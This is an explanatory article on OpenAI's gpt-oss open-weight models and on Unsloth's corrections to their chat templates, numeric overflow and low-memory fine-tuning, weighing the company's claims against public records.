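# Daniel Han and OpenAI's gpt-oss open-weight release in August 2025

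## The gpt-oss release and Daniel Han's part in it

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two language models that anyone may download, run and modify under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Daniel Han runs Unsloth with Michael Han. The company makes tools for running such models and for fine-tuning them, which means training them further on new examples, usually to adapt them to a task. Three days after the release, Unsloth published corrections to the code that formats conversations for gpt-oss and a way to train the smaller model in 14 GB of GPU memory. The Hans worked on the software around the models, and OpenAI lists neither of them as a contributor to the models themselves.

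### What OpenAI released

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns input into output. Raschka notes in *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss* that OpenAI had not released a language model's weights since GPT-2 in 2019. It had, however, released the weights of other kinds of models, such as Whisper and CLIP. In spring 2025, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, promised "a very capable open language model in the coming months" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

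Details of the models leaked a few days before the release. On 1 August, Daws (2025), in *Leak suggests OpenAIs open-source AI model release is imminent*, described deleted model repositories tagged "gpt-oss" and a configuration file, which lists the settings that software needs to load a model. The accounts behind the repositories included OpenAI staff, according to the copy of the article at TAO Daily. The file described only the larger model. In a Hacker News thread mirrored on frontpage, one commenter wrongly guessed that the 20b model was "dense", meaning that every piece of text passes through all of its weights. OpenAI made light of the leak in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), where one sample output shows gpt-oss-120b searching the web for its own leaked specifications and, after more than two dozen calls to a browsing tool, finding an article that gave them correctly.

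OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with the release, gives the full specifications. Both models handle text only.

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Layers | 36 | 24 |
| Experts per layer | 128 | 32 |
| Experts used per token | 4 | 4 |
| Size of the weights | 60.8 GiB | 12.8 GiB |
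| Memory needed, per OpenAI | one 80 GB GPU | 16 GB |

The gap between total and active parameters comes from a design known as mixture of experts, in which each token (a word or part of a word) passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. In every layer of gpt-oss a small component, the router, gives each expert a score for the current token. The software keeps the four experts with the highest scores, runs the token through those four, and adds up their outputs:

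output = p₁E₁(x) + p₂E₂(x) + p₃E₃(x) + p₄E₄(x)

Here x is the token's current representation, E₁ to E₄ are the chosen experts, and the p's are their scores after a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive shares summing to 1. The larger model uses about 4% of its parameters for each token. This saves time but not storage, because all the experts must be available in case the next token uses different ones.

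OpenAI saved storage through its choice of number format, the rule for representing a number in a fixed number of bits. Language models commonly use 16 bits per weight, either in float16, which is more precise but overflows above 65,504, or in bfloat16, which is less precise but has a far larger range. For the experts in gpt-oss, OpenAI chose MXFP4, which stores each weight in 4 bits and adds a shared 8-bit scale for each block of 32 weights, for a total of 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight. The expert blocks contain 114.7 billion parameters, nearly all of the larger model. They take up about 61 GB instead of the 229 GB a 16-bit format would need, so the model fits on a single large GPU. OpenAI did the later stages of training with the weights already in this format. It also ran every evaluation that way, according to the *gpt-oss* repository's README, so the published scores are for the compressed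 models that people download.

Both models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a line in the instructions such as "Reasoning: low" sets how long the chain tends to be. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, gpt-oss-120b without tools scored 50.4% at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high.

OpenAI compared the larger model with o4-mini and the smaller with o3-mini, two of its own reasoning models whose weights it had kept private. The announcement and the model card differ in tone here. In the announcement OpenAI wrote that gpt-oss-120b "matches or exceeds" o4-mini on competition coding, general problem solving and tool calling, and does better still on health questions and competition mathematics. In the card it wrote that the model "approaches" o4-mini. These are the scores from OpenAI's charts and tables in the card, with gpt-oss at high effort:

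| Test | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini | gpt-oss-20b | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025)* | 97.9% | 99.5% | 91.7% | 86.5% |
| Competition coding (Codeforces rating)* | 2622 | 2719 | 2230 | 2073 |
| Expert-level questions (HLE)* | 19.0% | 17.7% | 10.9% | 13.4% |
| College-level exams (MMLU) | 90.0% | 93.0% | 85.3% | 87.0% |
| PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 80.1% | 81.4% | 71.5% | 77.0% |
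| Software engineering (SWE-bench Verified) | 62.4% | 68.1% | 60.7% | 49.3% |
| Function calling (Tau-Bench Retail) | 67.8% | 65.6% | 54.8% | 57.6% |
| Health conversations (HealthBench) | 57.6% | 50.1% | 42.5% | 37.8% |

*On these three tests the first pair of models had tools and the second pair did not.

The scores fit the model card's wording better than the announcement's. gpt-oss-120b beats o4-mini on three of the eight tests and trails it on five, including coding and mathematics, where OpenAI had announced that it matched or beat o4-mini. The smaller model beats o3-mini on four of its eight tests and trails it on the other four. These were still strong results for models that people could run on their own hardware.

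### Why correct weights can behave badly

gpt-oss is an open-weight release, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, whether or not the training data and code are public. Press coverage often used the broader term "open source"; Fortune (2025), for example, placed it in "open-source AI". The European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* entry labels it open-weight, and the index's criteria for openness go well beyond weights, to documentation of the datasets and open licences for the data sources and training code. OpenAI described its training data only in outline, as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, so outsiders cannot repeat the training. Few could afford to anyway, since the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 GPUs, or about 240 years on a single one.

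Running a model's weights takes software that writes the conversation out as text, splits the text into tokens, does the arithmetic with the weights, and sorts the output into reasoning, tool calls and an answer. OpenAI handles this when people use a closed model through ChatGPT, but with gpt-oss the job fell to whoever hosted the model. OpenAI named fourteen launch partners for deployment alone, from cloud companies such as AWS to programs for home computers such as Ollama and LM Studio. OpenAI said it published a "model card" instead of the "system card" it would normally publish because other people would build the systems.

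The first of those steps is handled by the chat template, a small program, usually written in Jinja, that turns a list of messages into the exact text a model reads. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on its own conversation format, Harmony, in which special markers separate the messages and each message carries its author's role. A further label, the channel, separates the model's reasoning ("analysis") from tool calls ("commentary") and from the answer for the user ("final"). For example, a user might ask for the temperature in San Francisco, and the model might call a weather function. Before the model can reply, the template has to write out the question, the reasoning, the call with its arguments and the temperature the function returned, in the right order and under the right labels. The template also has to leave out reasoning from earlier turns, which OpenAI tells developers to remove in the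 model card. OpenAI also calls proper deployment "critical" to getting the models' best performance there.

OpenAI released a library called Harmony, in Python and Rust, that produces that text directly. But the programs that run models generally use a Jinja template instead, and Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library applies one automatically. Harmony and the template were written separately but had to produce the same characters from the same conversation. Where their output differed, Harmony was the better guide because it was OpenAI's own implementation of the format used in training.

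A small formatting mismatch can matter because the model was trained on text in one particular layout. An extra line break or a wrong label, which a person would hardly notice in a transcript, produces a different sequence of tokens, possibly one that never appeared in the training data. The software does not crash and the model still produces fluent text, but its answers may be worse or its tool calls malformed. A user who has never seen it work properly will probably conclude that the model is weak. Number formats can also cause errors, since a value too large for float16 becomes infinity and can corrupt every calculation that depends on it.

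In the first week after the release, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz held back from a firm verdict in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, partly because of reports that many people had configured the models wrongly, "which could lead to clouded impressions".

### Unsloth before and after the release

Daniel and Michael Han had dealt with this kind of fault before. In January 2025 they examined Phi-4, an open-weight model from Microsoft. Willison, an experienced user of such models, recalls in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* that he had seen odd end-of-message markers at the end of its replies without knowing why. The Hans went through the model's supporting files and traced the problem to Microsoft's definition of the tokenizer, the part that cuts text into tokens. They also found a smaller bug in the chat template. They then published repaired copies on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing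 models, in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers.

Unsloth already had a following when gpt-oss launched in August. Reddit users were looking out for its versions of the models on launch day, and one described Unsloth's compressed models as "less buggy" than the alternatives, according to a digest in AI News (2025). These comments reflect Unsloth's reputation rather than any measurement of its models, but they help explain why people paid attention to the company's corrections.

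Daniel and Michael (2025) published the corrections on 8 August in a blog post, *Fine-tune gpt-oss with Unsloth*. They had run conversations through both OpenAI's Harmony library and the Jinja template then in circulation, found several differences, and fixed the template in all of Unsloth's copies of the models. The post also introduced the 14 GB training method, which made it possible to fine-tune gpt-oss-20b on the free GPUs in Google Colab.

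Both men signed the post, so it does not show which of them found what. Other people also contributed to the work. Unsloth's release notes for that month, *gpt-oss is here!* (2025), list another programmer, mmathew23, beside the entry for gpt-oss support, and Daniel Han's account, danielhanchen, beside a general update. The 8 August issue of AI News attributed the fixes to templates, channel labels and numerical precision to the "community" and cited Han's account. It is fair to call Han one of the people who found and repaired the faults, and probably the most visible of them.

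Unsloth also had something to gain, because its business depends on developers choosing its library and downloading its copies of models. In a notice on Hugging Face, it describes itself as an open-source project with a mission "to make local AI accessible to everyone", but the post of 8 August is partly an advertisement. In it, Daniel and Michael link to their notebook and uploads, promise training 1.5 times as fast with 70% less memory, and say that every other method needs at least 65 GB to train the smaller model. The repaired template helps everyone who runs gpt-oss, but it also gives developers a reason to download the model from Unsloth instead of from OpenAI. Developers have continued to download other models from Unsloth. In *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, Willison (2026) describes using Unsloth's compressed files to test a new Chinese model in August 2026.

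The commercial interest matters more for the post's speed and memory figures, which come from Unsloth's own tests on a set-up it chose, than for the template faults. OpenAI's library is public, so anyone can check the faults by running the same conversation through both programs and comparing the results character by character.

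## How the chat templates departed from OpenAI's format

### The Harmony format

In OpenAI's Harmony format, the messages in a conversation are joined into one string of text. Each message has a header, which names the author and often a channel, followed by the content. The markers between these parts are single tokens that OpenAI added to the tokenizer for this purpose.

| Marker | What it does |
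|---|---|
| start | opens a message; the author's role comes next |
| channel | comes before the name of the channel |
| constrain | comes before the data type of a tool's input |
| message | ends the header and begins the content |
| end | closes an ordinary message |
| call | closes a tool call, so that the software stops and runs the tool |
| return | closes the model's answer, so that the software stops |

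Harmony has five roles, and OpenAI trained the models to resolve conflicting instructions by rank: system, developer, user, assistant (the model itself), and tool. Most chat programs call a developer's instructions the "system prompt", but Harmony puts them in the developer message, along with descriptions of any functions the developer offers. According to XTuner's *Chat Template Description*, the system message covers built-in tools, background facts such as the knowledge cutoff, and the reasoning effort. If the developer doesn't choose an effort level, the template writes "Reasoning: medium".

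An example in OpenAI's model card shows how a short conversation should reach the model. The text opens with a system message that gives the model's identity, its knowledge cutoff and the date, and sets reasoning effort to low. It also lists the three valid channels, requires every message to have one, and directs function calls to the commentary channel. The developer message that follows has "Use a friendly tone." under an instructions heading and a weather function under a tools heading. The user then asks, "What is the weather like in SF?" The text ends with another start marker and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there.

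In the example, the model first writes and closes an analysis message, "Need to use function get_weather." It then opens a commentary message addressed to the function. The header labels the content as JSON, a common text format for structured data, and the content gives the location as San Francisco. The call marker ends the message. The host's software must then run the function and add the result as a new message, after which the model can write its answer in the final channel.

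OpenAI warns in the Harmony library's README that gpt-oss "will not work correctly" without this format. It also says that if people use the models through a provider such as Hugging Face or Ollama, the provider's software will handle the formatting. The faults Unsloth reported were in that software.

### Comparing the two outputs

Daniel and Michael tested the template with a six-message conversation. A user asks for 1 + 1 and gets the answer, then asks about the temperature in San Francisco. The assistant reasons that it needs a temperature tool and calls it, and the tool returns 19.9 degrees. The Hans compared the template's output with Harmony's and treated Harmony's as correct wherever the two differed. They also published a function that passes ordinary message lists directly to Harmony, so developers can avoid the template.

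Such a comparison can reveal only the faults that the chosen conversation triggers, and it does not measure how much each difference harms the model's answers. For example, the Hans' conversation contains no developer instructions, so it could not expose an error in how a template handles them.

The 8 August blog post lists three faults. Unsloth's *gpt-oss: How to Run Guide*, which the company has since revised, adds a fourth and notes that several versions of the template were circulating.

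### The four faults

The easiest fault to see concerns the arguments of a tool call. The template passes them through a filter called tojson, which turns structured data into JSON text. That works if the arguments arrive as structured data. In the Hans' test conversation they arrive as text that is already JSON:

```
{"location": "San Francisco, California, United States", "unit": "celsius"}
```

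The filter treats this as an ordinary string. It wraps the whole thing in quotation marks and puts a backslash before every quotation mark inside:

```
"{\"location\": \"San Francisco, California, United States\", \"unit\": \"celsius\"}"
```

The result has ten extra characters and is now a JSON string instead of an object with two fields. The model receives it as a record of its own earlier call and might copy the pattern in its next one, in which case a program that expects an object would receive a string. This concern is reasonable, but the Hans showed only that the text differed.

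The template also added line breaks at what Unsloth calls "some boundaries" between parts of the text, but the guide does not list those boundaries. The line breaks probably did less harm than the other faults because they left the words and labels intact.

In a potentially more serious error, which Unsloth found, the template put the reasoning that precedes a tool call in the final channel, which is for answers to the user, instead of the analysis channel. The model's input would then include an example of private reasoning presented as an answer. That reasoning would also stay in the conversation, because software that removes old reasoning identifies it by the analysis label.

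This fault seems to depend on how a developer arranges the messages. OpenAI's template, as a user quoted it in the Hugging Face discussion *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, already labelled reasoning as analysis if it was in the same message as the tool call. The Hans' test conversation instead puts the reasoning in a separate assistant message, as ordinary content, and leaves the reasoning field empty. Little besides the tool call that follows distinguishes such a message from an answer. The fault therefore affected developers who stored conversations this way, but others may never have encountered it.

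Unsloth later reported another fault, which was that some templates never used the final channel. They wrote the assistant's earlier answers with no channel, even though the system message requires one for every message. The model was therefore given examples that contradicted its instructions.

Neither the post nor the guide gives benchmark scores from before and after any of these corrections, so the size of any loss in quality is unknown. OpenAI's warning about the format suggests that some loss is likely, most likely in tool use, because two of the faults directly affect tool calls.

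### What reached OpenAI's repository

Unsloth's guide says that some of its fixes went "upstream", into OpenAI's official model repository on Hugging Face, and links to discussion 94 of gpt-oss-20b. The change proposed there is very small. qgallouedec, in *Update chat_template.jinja*, removed one line of the template and added the same line a little earlier. The account belongs to Quentin Gallouédec, who works at Hugging Face. The line writes two line breaks, and the edit moved it from just before the tools heading to just after the developer's instructions. The effect depends on what the developer message contains:

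| Developer message contains | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tools | blank line between them | blank line between them |
| Tools only | two line breaks before the heading | none |
| Instructions only | nothing after the instructions | two line breaks after them |

The change had been accepted into OpenAI's repository by 9 August 2025. A mirror of the repository has a copy, *Update chat_template.jinja (#94)*, credited to ai-modelscope and Gallouédec (2025) and timestamped 08:16 that day in UTC+8. It was still 8 August in the United States, the date of the Hans' post. The mirror does not show who approved the change.

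This only weakly supports Unsloth's statement. The edit concerns line breaks, one of the four faults, and does not change the backslashes or channel labels. The record credits Gallouédec and mentions neither Unsloth nor the Hans. Gallouédec may have acted on their comparison, but nothing in the discussion shows this.

AlSamCur123 uploaded a copy of Unsloth's corrected template as *OSSFine / chat_template.jinja*. According to its header, Unsloth edited the template from versions by OpenAI and ggml-org, the group behind llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers.

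### Did Unsloth's templates match Harmony exactly?

The Hans wrote on 8 August that all of Unsloth's versions were fixed, and that a comparison of Unsloth's format with Harmony's gave "no different characters". A user, gentry1337, got a different result with another conversation, as described in *Chat template differs from OpenAI's. Is it expected?* The prompts, dated 28 August 2025, used five short messages based on an Oasis song, with an instruction ("Let's sing!") and no tools. gentry1337 first compared OpenAI's 20b template with the one in Unsloth's 16-bit copy of gpt-oss-20b, then compared Unsloth's 20b template with its 120b one, and OpenAI's two templates with each other.

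| | OpenAI | Unsloth 20b | Unsloth 120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final label on the assistant's answers | yes | no | yes |
| Line about tool calls, with no tools present | no | yes | no |
| Two line breaks after the instructions | yes | no | no |

OpenAI's chat templates for the two model sizes matched, but Unsloth's differed from each other. The template in Unsloth's 20b copy omitted the final channel, a fault that Unsloth's guide attributes to "other chat templates". It also told the model where to send calls to "these tools" when there were no tools. Developers who fine-tuned the 20b model from this copy would have trained it on the wrong format unless they supplied their own template.

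Both of Unsloth's versions lacked the line breaks. It is harder to judge whether this was an error, because gentry1337 did not run the conversation through Harmony. OpenAI's template had the line breaks because of Gallouédec's edit, which Unsloth's guide presents as one of Unsloth's own fixes. Matthew Carrigan, a Hugging Face engineer who worked on the template, wrote in the discussion of the larger model that the team had tried to follow Harmony's actual output. If Gallouédec did the same, Harmony adds the line breaks and Unsloth's templates were wrong to omit them.

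A small edit from Daniel Han's account, danielhanchen, suggests how the unwanted line about tools might have got in. The edit, *Update chat_template.jinja*, changed the condition that controls the heading for built-in tools in Unsloth's 20b template. Previously, the template wrote the heading only if the list of tools had something in it. After the edit, it wrote the heading whenever the list was defined, even if there was nothing to put under it. A similar condition for developers' functions would produce the line that gentry1337 saw. This is a guess, because the edit is undated and affects a different part of the template.

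A mirrored copy of gentry1337's thread contains no reply from Unsloth. The Hans' claim may well have been true of the conversation they tested, which had no developer instructions, but three weeks later it was false for at least one upload.

### Other reports and repairs

Even Harmony was an imperfect standard in those first days. In the discussion of the larger model, the user zhuexe checked the template against OpenAI's 5 August guide to the format and found several mismatches. For instance, both the template and the Harmony library left out the constrain marker in tool calls, although the model writes that marker itself. An OpenAI employee explained that developers had to ask for the marker because calls to built-in tools usually omit it. Carrigan offered to make it the default for functions, but the discussion ends without a decision.

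Another user, ShaohonChen, reported that the template closed the assistant's earlier answers with the end marker, although OpenAI's guide specified the return marker. The OpenAI employee replied that the template was right and the guide was wrong, because the model writes the return marker when it finishes and the software should replace it with the end marker in later turns. zhuexe also found that a settings file did not list the call marker as a stopping point. The model could therefore keep writing after a tool call, and zhuexe wrote that it "kind of goes off the rails".

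The template also kept the reasoning that preceded each tool call, even after the model had given its final answer. Carrigan corrected this in *Chat template cleanups + latest fixes (#76)*. The revised template drops the reasoning if a final answer comes later in the conversation, and otherwise keeps it because the model may still be in the middle of the task.

That rule complicates training because a new answer changes the text of earlier turns. In *Add prefix-preserving training chat template for GPT-OSS* (February 2026), Gallouédec proposed a separate template for Hugging Face's training library TRL that leaves all earlier text unchanged when a message is added. Other developers stopped using Jinja for this, and vllm-mlx's *vllm_mlx.utils.harmony_render* describes an engine that passes gpt-oss conversations directly to OpenAI's library, much as the Hans' function does.

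Some faults crashed programs. When a model calls a tool without writing any text, OpenAI's API returns a message whose content is null, meaning "nothing". The gpt-oss template checked whether a content field was present and then searched it for channel markers. Searching a null value raises an error, so a program that added the message to its history crashed on the next step. A proposal on Hugging Face, *Fix TypeError when an assistant tool call has content: null*, skips the search when the field is empty. Its author ran 49 kinds of conversation through the old and new versions, and every one that had worked before produced identical text. The *GPT-OSS Improved Chat Template*, a third-party template built on Unsloth's, also handles null content and prevents a crash on an empty list of tool calls.

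One user did measure how a template affected results. The standard system message lists the commentary channel even when a request includes no tools. The user proposed on Hugging Face to remove the channel from the message in that case, and tested gpt-oss-20b on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, with no tools in the request itself.

| Test | Commentary listed | Commentary removed |
|---|---|---|
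| Simple calls, Python | 1.8% | 36.6% |
| Simple calls, Java | 18.0% | 60.5% |
| Simple calls, JavaScript | 13.0% | 56.5% |
| Simple calls, live | 3.1% | 36.7% |
| Relevance, live | 3.1% | 41.4% |
| Multi-turn | 0.2% | 14.6% |
| Irrelevance | 99.9% | 93.8% |

The user describes the original failures as silent. Probably the model sent its calls to the commentary channel, and the scoring program looked for them in the answer and found nothing. The irrelevance score fits this explanation, since that test counts making no call as correct, so a model with an empty answer passes almost every time.

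These large differences came from one short change, and they show that a template can make a working model look broken. They do not support the user's claim that the default template breaks "nearly every non-tool-call task", because all seven tests are about function calling. OpenAI's own tests also used the default system prompt, and the larger model still did well on the AIME without tools. The fault is also separate from the four that Unsloth reported, so these scores cannot replace the missing measurements of those four. The proposal does not show whether OpenAI adopted it.

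Unsloth also corrected its own advice on sampling temperature. An early version of its guide gave 0.6 as OpenAI's recommendation, and the current version gives 1.0. Temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most likely next token. If the model gives two candidates probabilities of 70% and 30%, a temperature of 1.0 leaves them unchanged, while 0.6 shifts them to about 80% and 20%. The guide gives no reason for the change. People who copied the early settings got less varied output than the current guide recommends, even if their template was correct.

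## Number overflow, and training gpt-oss on small GPUs

Even with a correct template, the arithmetic inside gpt-oss failed on some older GPUs, mostly during fine-tuning. In each step of fine-tuning, the software runs some examples through the model, measures the error as a number called the loss, works backwards to find how each trainable weight contributed to it, and adjusts those weights slightly. This produces a huge number of intermediate results, called activations, and each one has to fit the number format in use.

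### How one large number ruins a training run

OpenAI trained gpt-oss in bfloat16, and some of its activations exceed float16's limit of 65,504. Unlike newer GPUs, Nvidia's T4, which Google offers free in Colab, does not handle bfloat16 directly, so software on a T4 usually falls back to float16.

A GPU stores an activation of 75,000 as 74,752 in bfloat16, an error of about 0.3%, but as infinity in float16. Before its next block of calculations, gpt-oss divides all of a token's activations by their root mean square, which is now also infinite. The finite activations become zero, and the infinite one becomes "not a number" (NaN) because infinity divided by infinity is undefined. The next matrix multiplication spreads the NaN to every result for that token. The loss becomes NaN, and the update then writes NaN into the weights being trained.

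In Unsloth's *Long Context gpt-oss Training*, the company traced the largest activations to the experts' down projections. An expert multiplies its input x by two matrices, "gate" and "up", combines the results, and multiplies them by a third matrix, "down". The code in LLM Compressor's *llmcompressor.modeling.gpt_oss* follows this pattern:

g = gate(x), cut off above 7

u = up(x), cut off above 7 and below −7

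output = down((u + 1) × g × sigmoid(1.702 × g))

The sigmoid function returns a number between 0 and 1, so nothing larger than 8 × 7 = 56 enters the down projection. But each output of that projection is a weighted sum of 2,880 such numbers, and OpenAI put no limit on the sum.

Unsloth found that training entirely in float16 went to infinity at step 50. Users had also reported that long runs of QLoRA, a low-memory kind of fine-tuning explained below, diverged after about 60 steps and eventually crashed. This happened only on GPUs without bfloat16, such as the T4. QLoRA runs on the A100 and H100 data-centre GPUs were unaffected, and so was ordinary LoRA on float16 GPUs. A demonstration of a few dozen steps would have finished before anything went wrong, which may be why users found the problem first. The problem was awkward for Unsloth because free training on Colab was the main attraction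 of its launch post.

Unsloth's solution was to keep the large numbers out of float16. According to its guide, Unsloth's software runs the experts in bfloat16 and keeps their results in bfloat16 or the 32-bit format float32. On a T4 it uses float32 instead of bfloat16, and on float16 machines it also moves other operations, such as the router, to float32. Each float32 number takes twice as much memory as a float16 number. Unsloth announced on 28 August that the loss now followed the same curve on all GPUs, and published the curves.

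### The missing activation limit

Daniel Han also fixed a bug in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which did not apply the cut-off at 7 when running gpt-oss in MXFP4. The bug affected people who only used the model as well as those who trained it.

For example, if the gate gives 20 and the up matrix gives 10, the correct calculation cuts both to 7 and passes about 56 to the down projection. Without the cut-off, it passes 11 × 20 = 220, almost four times as much. Such a large number never occurred in training.

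Costello and Hsu (2025), in *What's actually different about GPT-OSS?*, suggest that OpenAI added the cut-off to control a few huge outliers. They point out that 7 is already very large, since the inputs to each matrix have a typical size of 1. If they are right, the fault would have changed only a few activations, but by a lot, and users could easily have missed it. Neither Unsloth nor Hugging Face published scores from before and after the repair.

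The credit for this fix is clearer than for the template corrections. Hugging Face's *Releases* list it under Han's account, danielhanchen, and credit matthewdouglas with a separate change that made MXFP4 work on GPUs as old as the T4.

### Why gpt-oss was hard to train

Fine-tuning all of a model's weights takes several times as much memory as running it. LoRA avoids most of this by leaving the original weight matrix W fixed and training two small matrices, A and B, whose product the software adds to it:

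W′ = W + BA

A 2,880 by 2,880 matrix has 8.3 million weights. At rank 32, A has 32 rows and B has 32 columns, so the two small matrices have 184,320 weights in total, about 2% as many. QLoRA saves more memory by storing each weight of the fixed matrix W in 4 bits.

OpenAI had already put the experts into a 4-bit format, MXFP4, so gpt-oss looked ideal for QLoRA, but the GPU programs, or kernels, that OpenAI released for this format handled only the forward calculation, y = Wx. That is enough to run the model. To train it, the GPU also has to carry the error signal back through the same matrix, multiplying by W with its rows and columns swapped. It must do this even when W is fixed, because earlier layers may contain trainable matrices.

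The way the experts were stored made things harder. Quantization tools, which convert weights to fewer bits, generally look for a model's linear layers, a standard component of the PyTorch library, and replace them one by one. In gpt-oss the experts are plain blocks of parameters instead, so the tools passed over them. They are also most of the model. At MXFP4's 4.25 bits per weight, they take up about a quarter of their 16-bit size:

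| Part of gpt-oss-20b | Parameters | All in 16 bits | Experts in MXFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 19.12 billion | 38.2 GB | 10.2 GB |
| Everything else | 1.79 billion | 3.6 GB | 3.6 GB |
| Total | 20.91 billion | 41.8 GB | 13.7 GB |

The last total equals 12.8 GiB, the size OpenAI gives for the download. The obvious way to train the model was to convert the experts back to 16 bits, which tripled the memory needed for the weights.

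Unsloth instead converted the experts into linear layers and stored them in NF4, another 4-bit format that the bitsandbytes library already supported for training. The guide describes this as slightly slower but "a worthwhile trade-off", and gives no figure for the slowdown.

Converting the weights to NF4 also rounds them a second time, because NF4's 16 permitted values differ from MXFP4's. For example, if the largest weight in a block is 6, a weight that MXFP4 stores as 3 becomes about 2.64 in NF4. OpenAI had trained the model to work with MXFP4's rounding, but not with NF4's. The error is probably tolerable, since QLoRA normally works with rounded weights, but the Hans' launch post includes no accuracy measurements to confirm this.

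The late-August release notes from Unsloth (2025) credit mmathew23, who wrote the library's first patch to support gpt-oss, with a change that lets models load in float32. They credit Han with a patch called "Fix GPT OSS".

### Do the memory figures hold up?

Unsloth gives these minimum requirements:

| | QLoRA | LoRA in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 14 GB | 44 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65 GB | 210 GB |

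The 44 GB figure is plausible because the weights take up about 42 GB, which leaves a little room. Unsloth's 210 GB figure for the larger model is too low unless some of the weights are stored outside the GPU or in a smaller format. At 16 bits, that model's 116.8 billion parameters take up 234 GB, or 218 GiB, before training starts.

The launch post's figures for savings also vary. In the text, Daniel and Michael claim 70% less memory and contexts 10 times as long, but their table lists "more than 50%" and 5 times. Unsloth's release notes, *gpt-oss is here!*, give the memory saving as 50%. The table can't show which figures are right because the standard method ran out of memory in the test, leaving no measurement to compare with.

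The post's claim that every other method needs at least 65 GB to train the smaller model was wrong. Three days earlier, on 5 August, the rival training library LLaMA-Factory (2025) had published a LoRA recipe for a single GPU with more than 44 GB. Axolotl's documentation gives about 44 GiB for its LoRA recipe. It also has a recipe for training all of the smaller model's weights on two 24 GB GPUs by moving some data off the GPUs.

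Unsloth's 14 GB is still 68% less than 44 GB, close to the claim in the text. Most of that saving comes from storing the experts in 4 bits. Neither rival's guide has a recipe that fits in 14 GB, so Unsloth made training possible on much cheaper hardware.

Yuki Maeda, an intern at the software company Fixstars, used Unsloth to fine-tune gpt-oss-120b on a single 96 GB GPU and on a single 80 GB H100. The model learned to reply to encyclopedia articles with their titles. This confirms that the larger model can train on one GPU, though Maeda did not test the 65 GB minimum or compare Unsloth with another library on the same model.

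Maeda also noticed that Unsloth was training only 5,971,968 parameters, although the settings included the experts as well as the attention layers. That total exactly matches the attention layers alone, since at Maeda's rank of 8 the four attention matrices in each of the 36 layers need 165,888 trainable parameters. Training all the experts too would have added about 637 million parameters, which would need another 10 GB of memory in a common set-up that uses 16 bytes per trained parameter.

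The same problem probably affected the launch figure of 14 GB. The Hans wrote that they had applied QLoRA at rank 32 to all the linear layers, including those in the experts. In gpt-oss-20b, that would add about 425 million trainable parameters to the experts. These would take 1.7 GB in float32, before counting anything else needed to train them, but the 4-bit model leaves little more than 1 GB free. The 14 GB figure therefore probably applied to more limited training than the post described. Such training can be enough to change a model's style or output format, as in Maeda's test, but it leaves more than 90% of the model without any trainable additions.

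In *Unsloth gpt-oss-120b finetune on DGX Spark*, a user of Nvidia's small desktop machine cited the advertised 65 GB minimum and reported an insufficient GPU memory error while loading the model. The DGX Spark's processor and GPU share one pool of memory, so the software may have miscounted what was available. The reply referred the user to updated instructions.

### Attention sinks and longer contexts

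Memory use also depends on the context length, the number of tokens the model handles at once. In attention, a model scores each earlier token's relevance to the current one, turns the scores into shares with a softmax, and mixes information from the tokens in those proportions. The shares normally sum to 1, so the model has to attend to some tokens even when none are relevant.

OpenAI removed this constraint by giving each attention head, one of 64 parallel attention calculations in a layer, a learned number s called an attention sink. If xᵢ is the score of token i, its share becomes:

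shareᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(s) + Σ exp(xⱼ))

If two tokens score 1 and 0, an ordinary softmax gives them shares of 73% and 27%. Adding a sink with a score of 2 lowers those shares to about 24% and 9%. The sink absorbs the other 67% and adds no content.

The sinks matter because every second layer of gpt-oss attends to only the last 128 tokens. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, which Unsloth cites, found that models tend to put a lot of attention weight on the first few tokens and do badly when a sliding window cuts those tokens off. A model with a learned sink can put that weight on the sink instead.

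But the sinks also ruled out some of the fast attention software. A simple program stores a score for every pair of tokens. At 8,192 tokens, with 64 heads and 16 bits per score, the scores take up 8.6 GB for a single layer, and doubling the context quadruples that. Faster programs process the scores in small pieces without storing them all at once, which makes it harder to add an extra term to the sum. According to the Hans, one of the faster programs, FlashAttention 3, had no backward pass for sinks, so it was unsuitable for training gpt-oss.

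Unsloth turned to Flex Attention, a PyTorch tool that generates fast attention programs from custom rules. The company credits Rohan Pandey, whose earlier version for gpt-oss "directly inspired" its own. One method is to calculate ordinary attention and then multiply the result by

Σ exp(xⱼ) / (exp(s) + Σ exp(xⱼ))

which corrects for the sink afterwards. In the example above, the factor is 0.33. Hugging Face's documentation describes this method. Unsloth tried it, found a somewhat larger numerical error, and instead treated the sink as an extra token at the start of the sequence. It then checked that the training loss matched that of a standard Hugging Face run. Along the way, Unsloth noticed that the usual Flex Attention example would let each token see 129 tokens where OpenAI's code allows 128, and corrected for that too.

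On 28 August, *Long context gpt-oss Fine-tuning* (Daniel and Michael, 2025) reported that one 80 GB H100 could train on contexts of 81,000 tokens with QLoRA or 60,000 with bfloat16 LoRA, compared with about 9,000 for other software. It also compared memory use, in GB, for bfloat16 LoRA on gpt-oss-20b with that of the fine-tuning recipe in OpenAI's cookbook. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

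| Context length | Unsloth | OpenAI's recipe | With FlashAttention 3 | Saving against OpenAI's recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 45.2 | 47.3 | 46.6 | 4% |
| 2,048 | 45.9 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 10% |
| 4,096 | 47.1 | 71.1 | 56.1 | 34% |
| 8,192 | 49.3 | out of memory | 68.7 | – |
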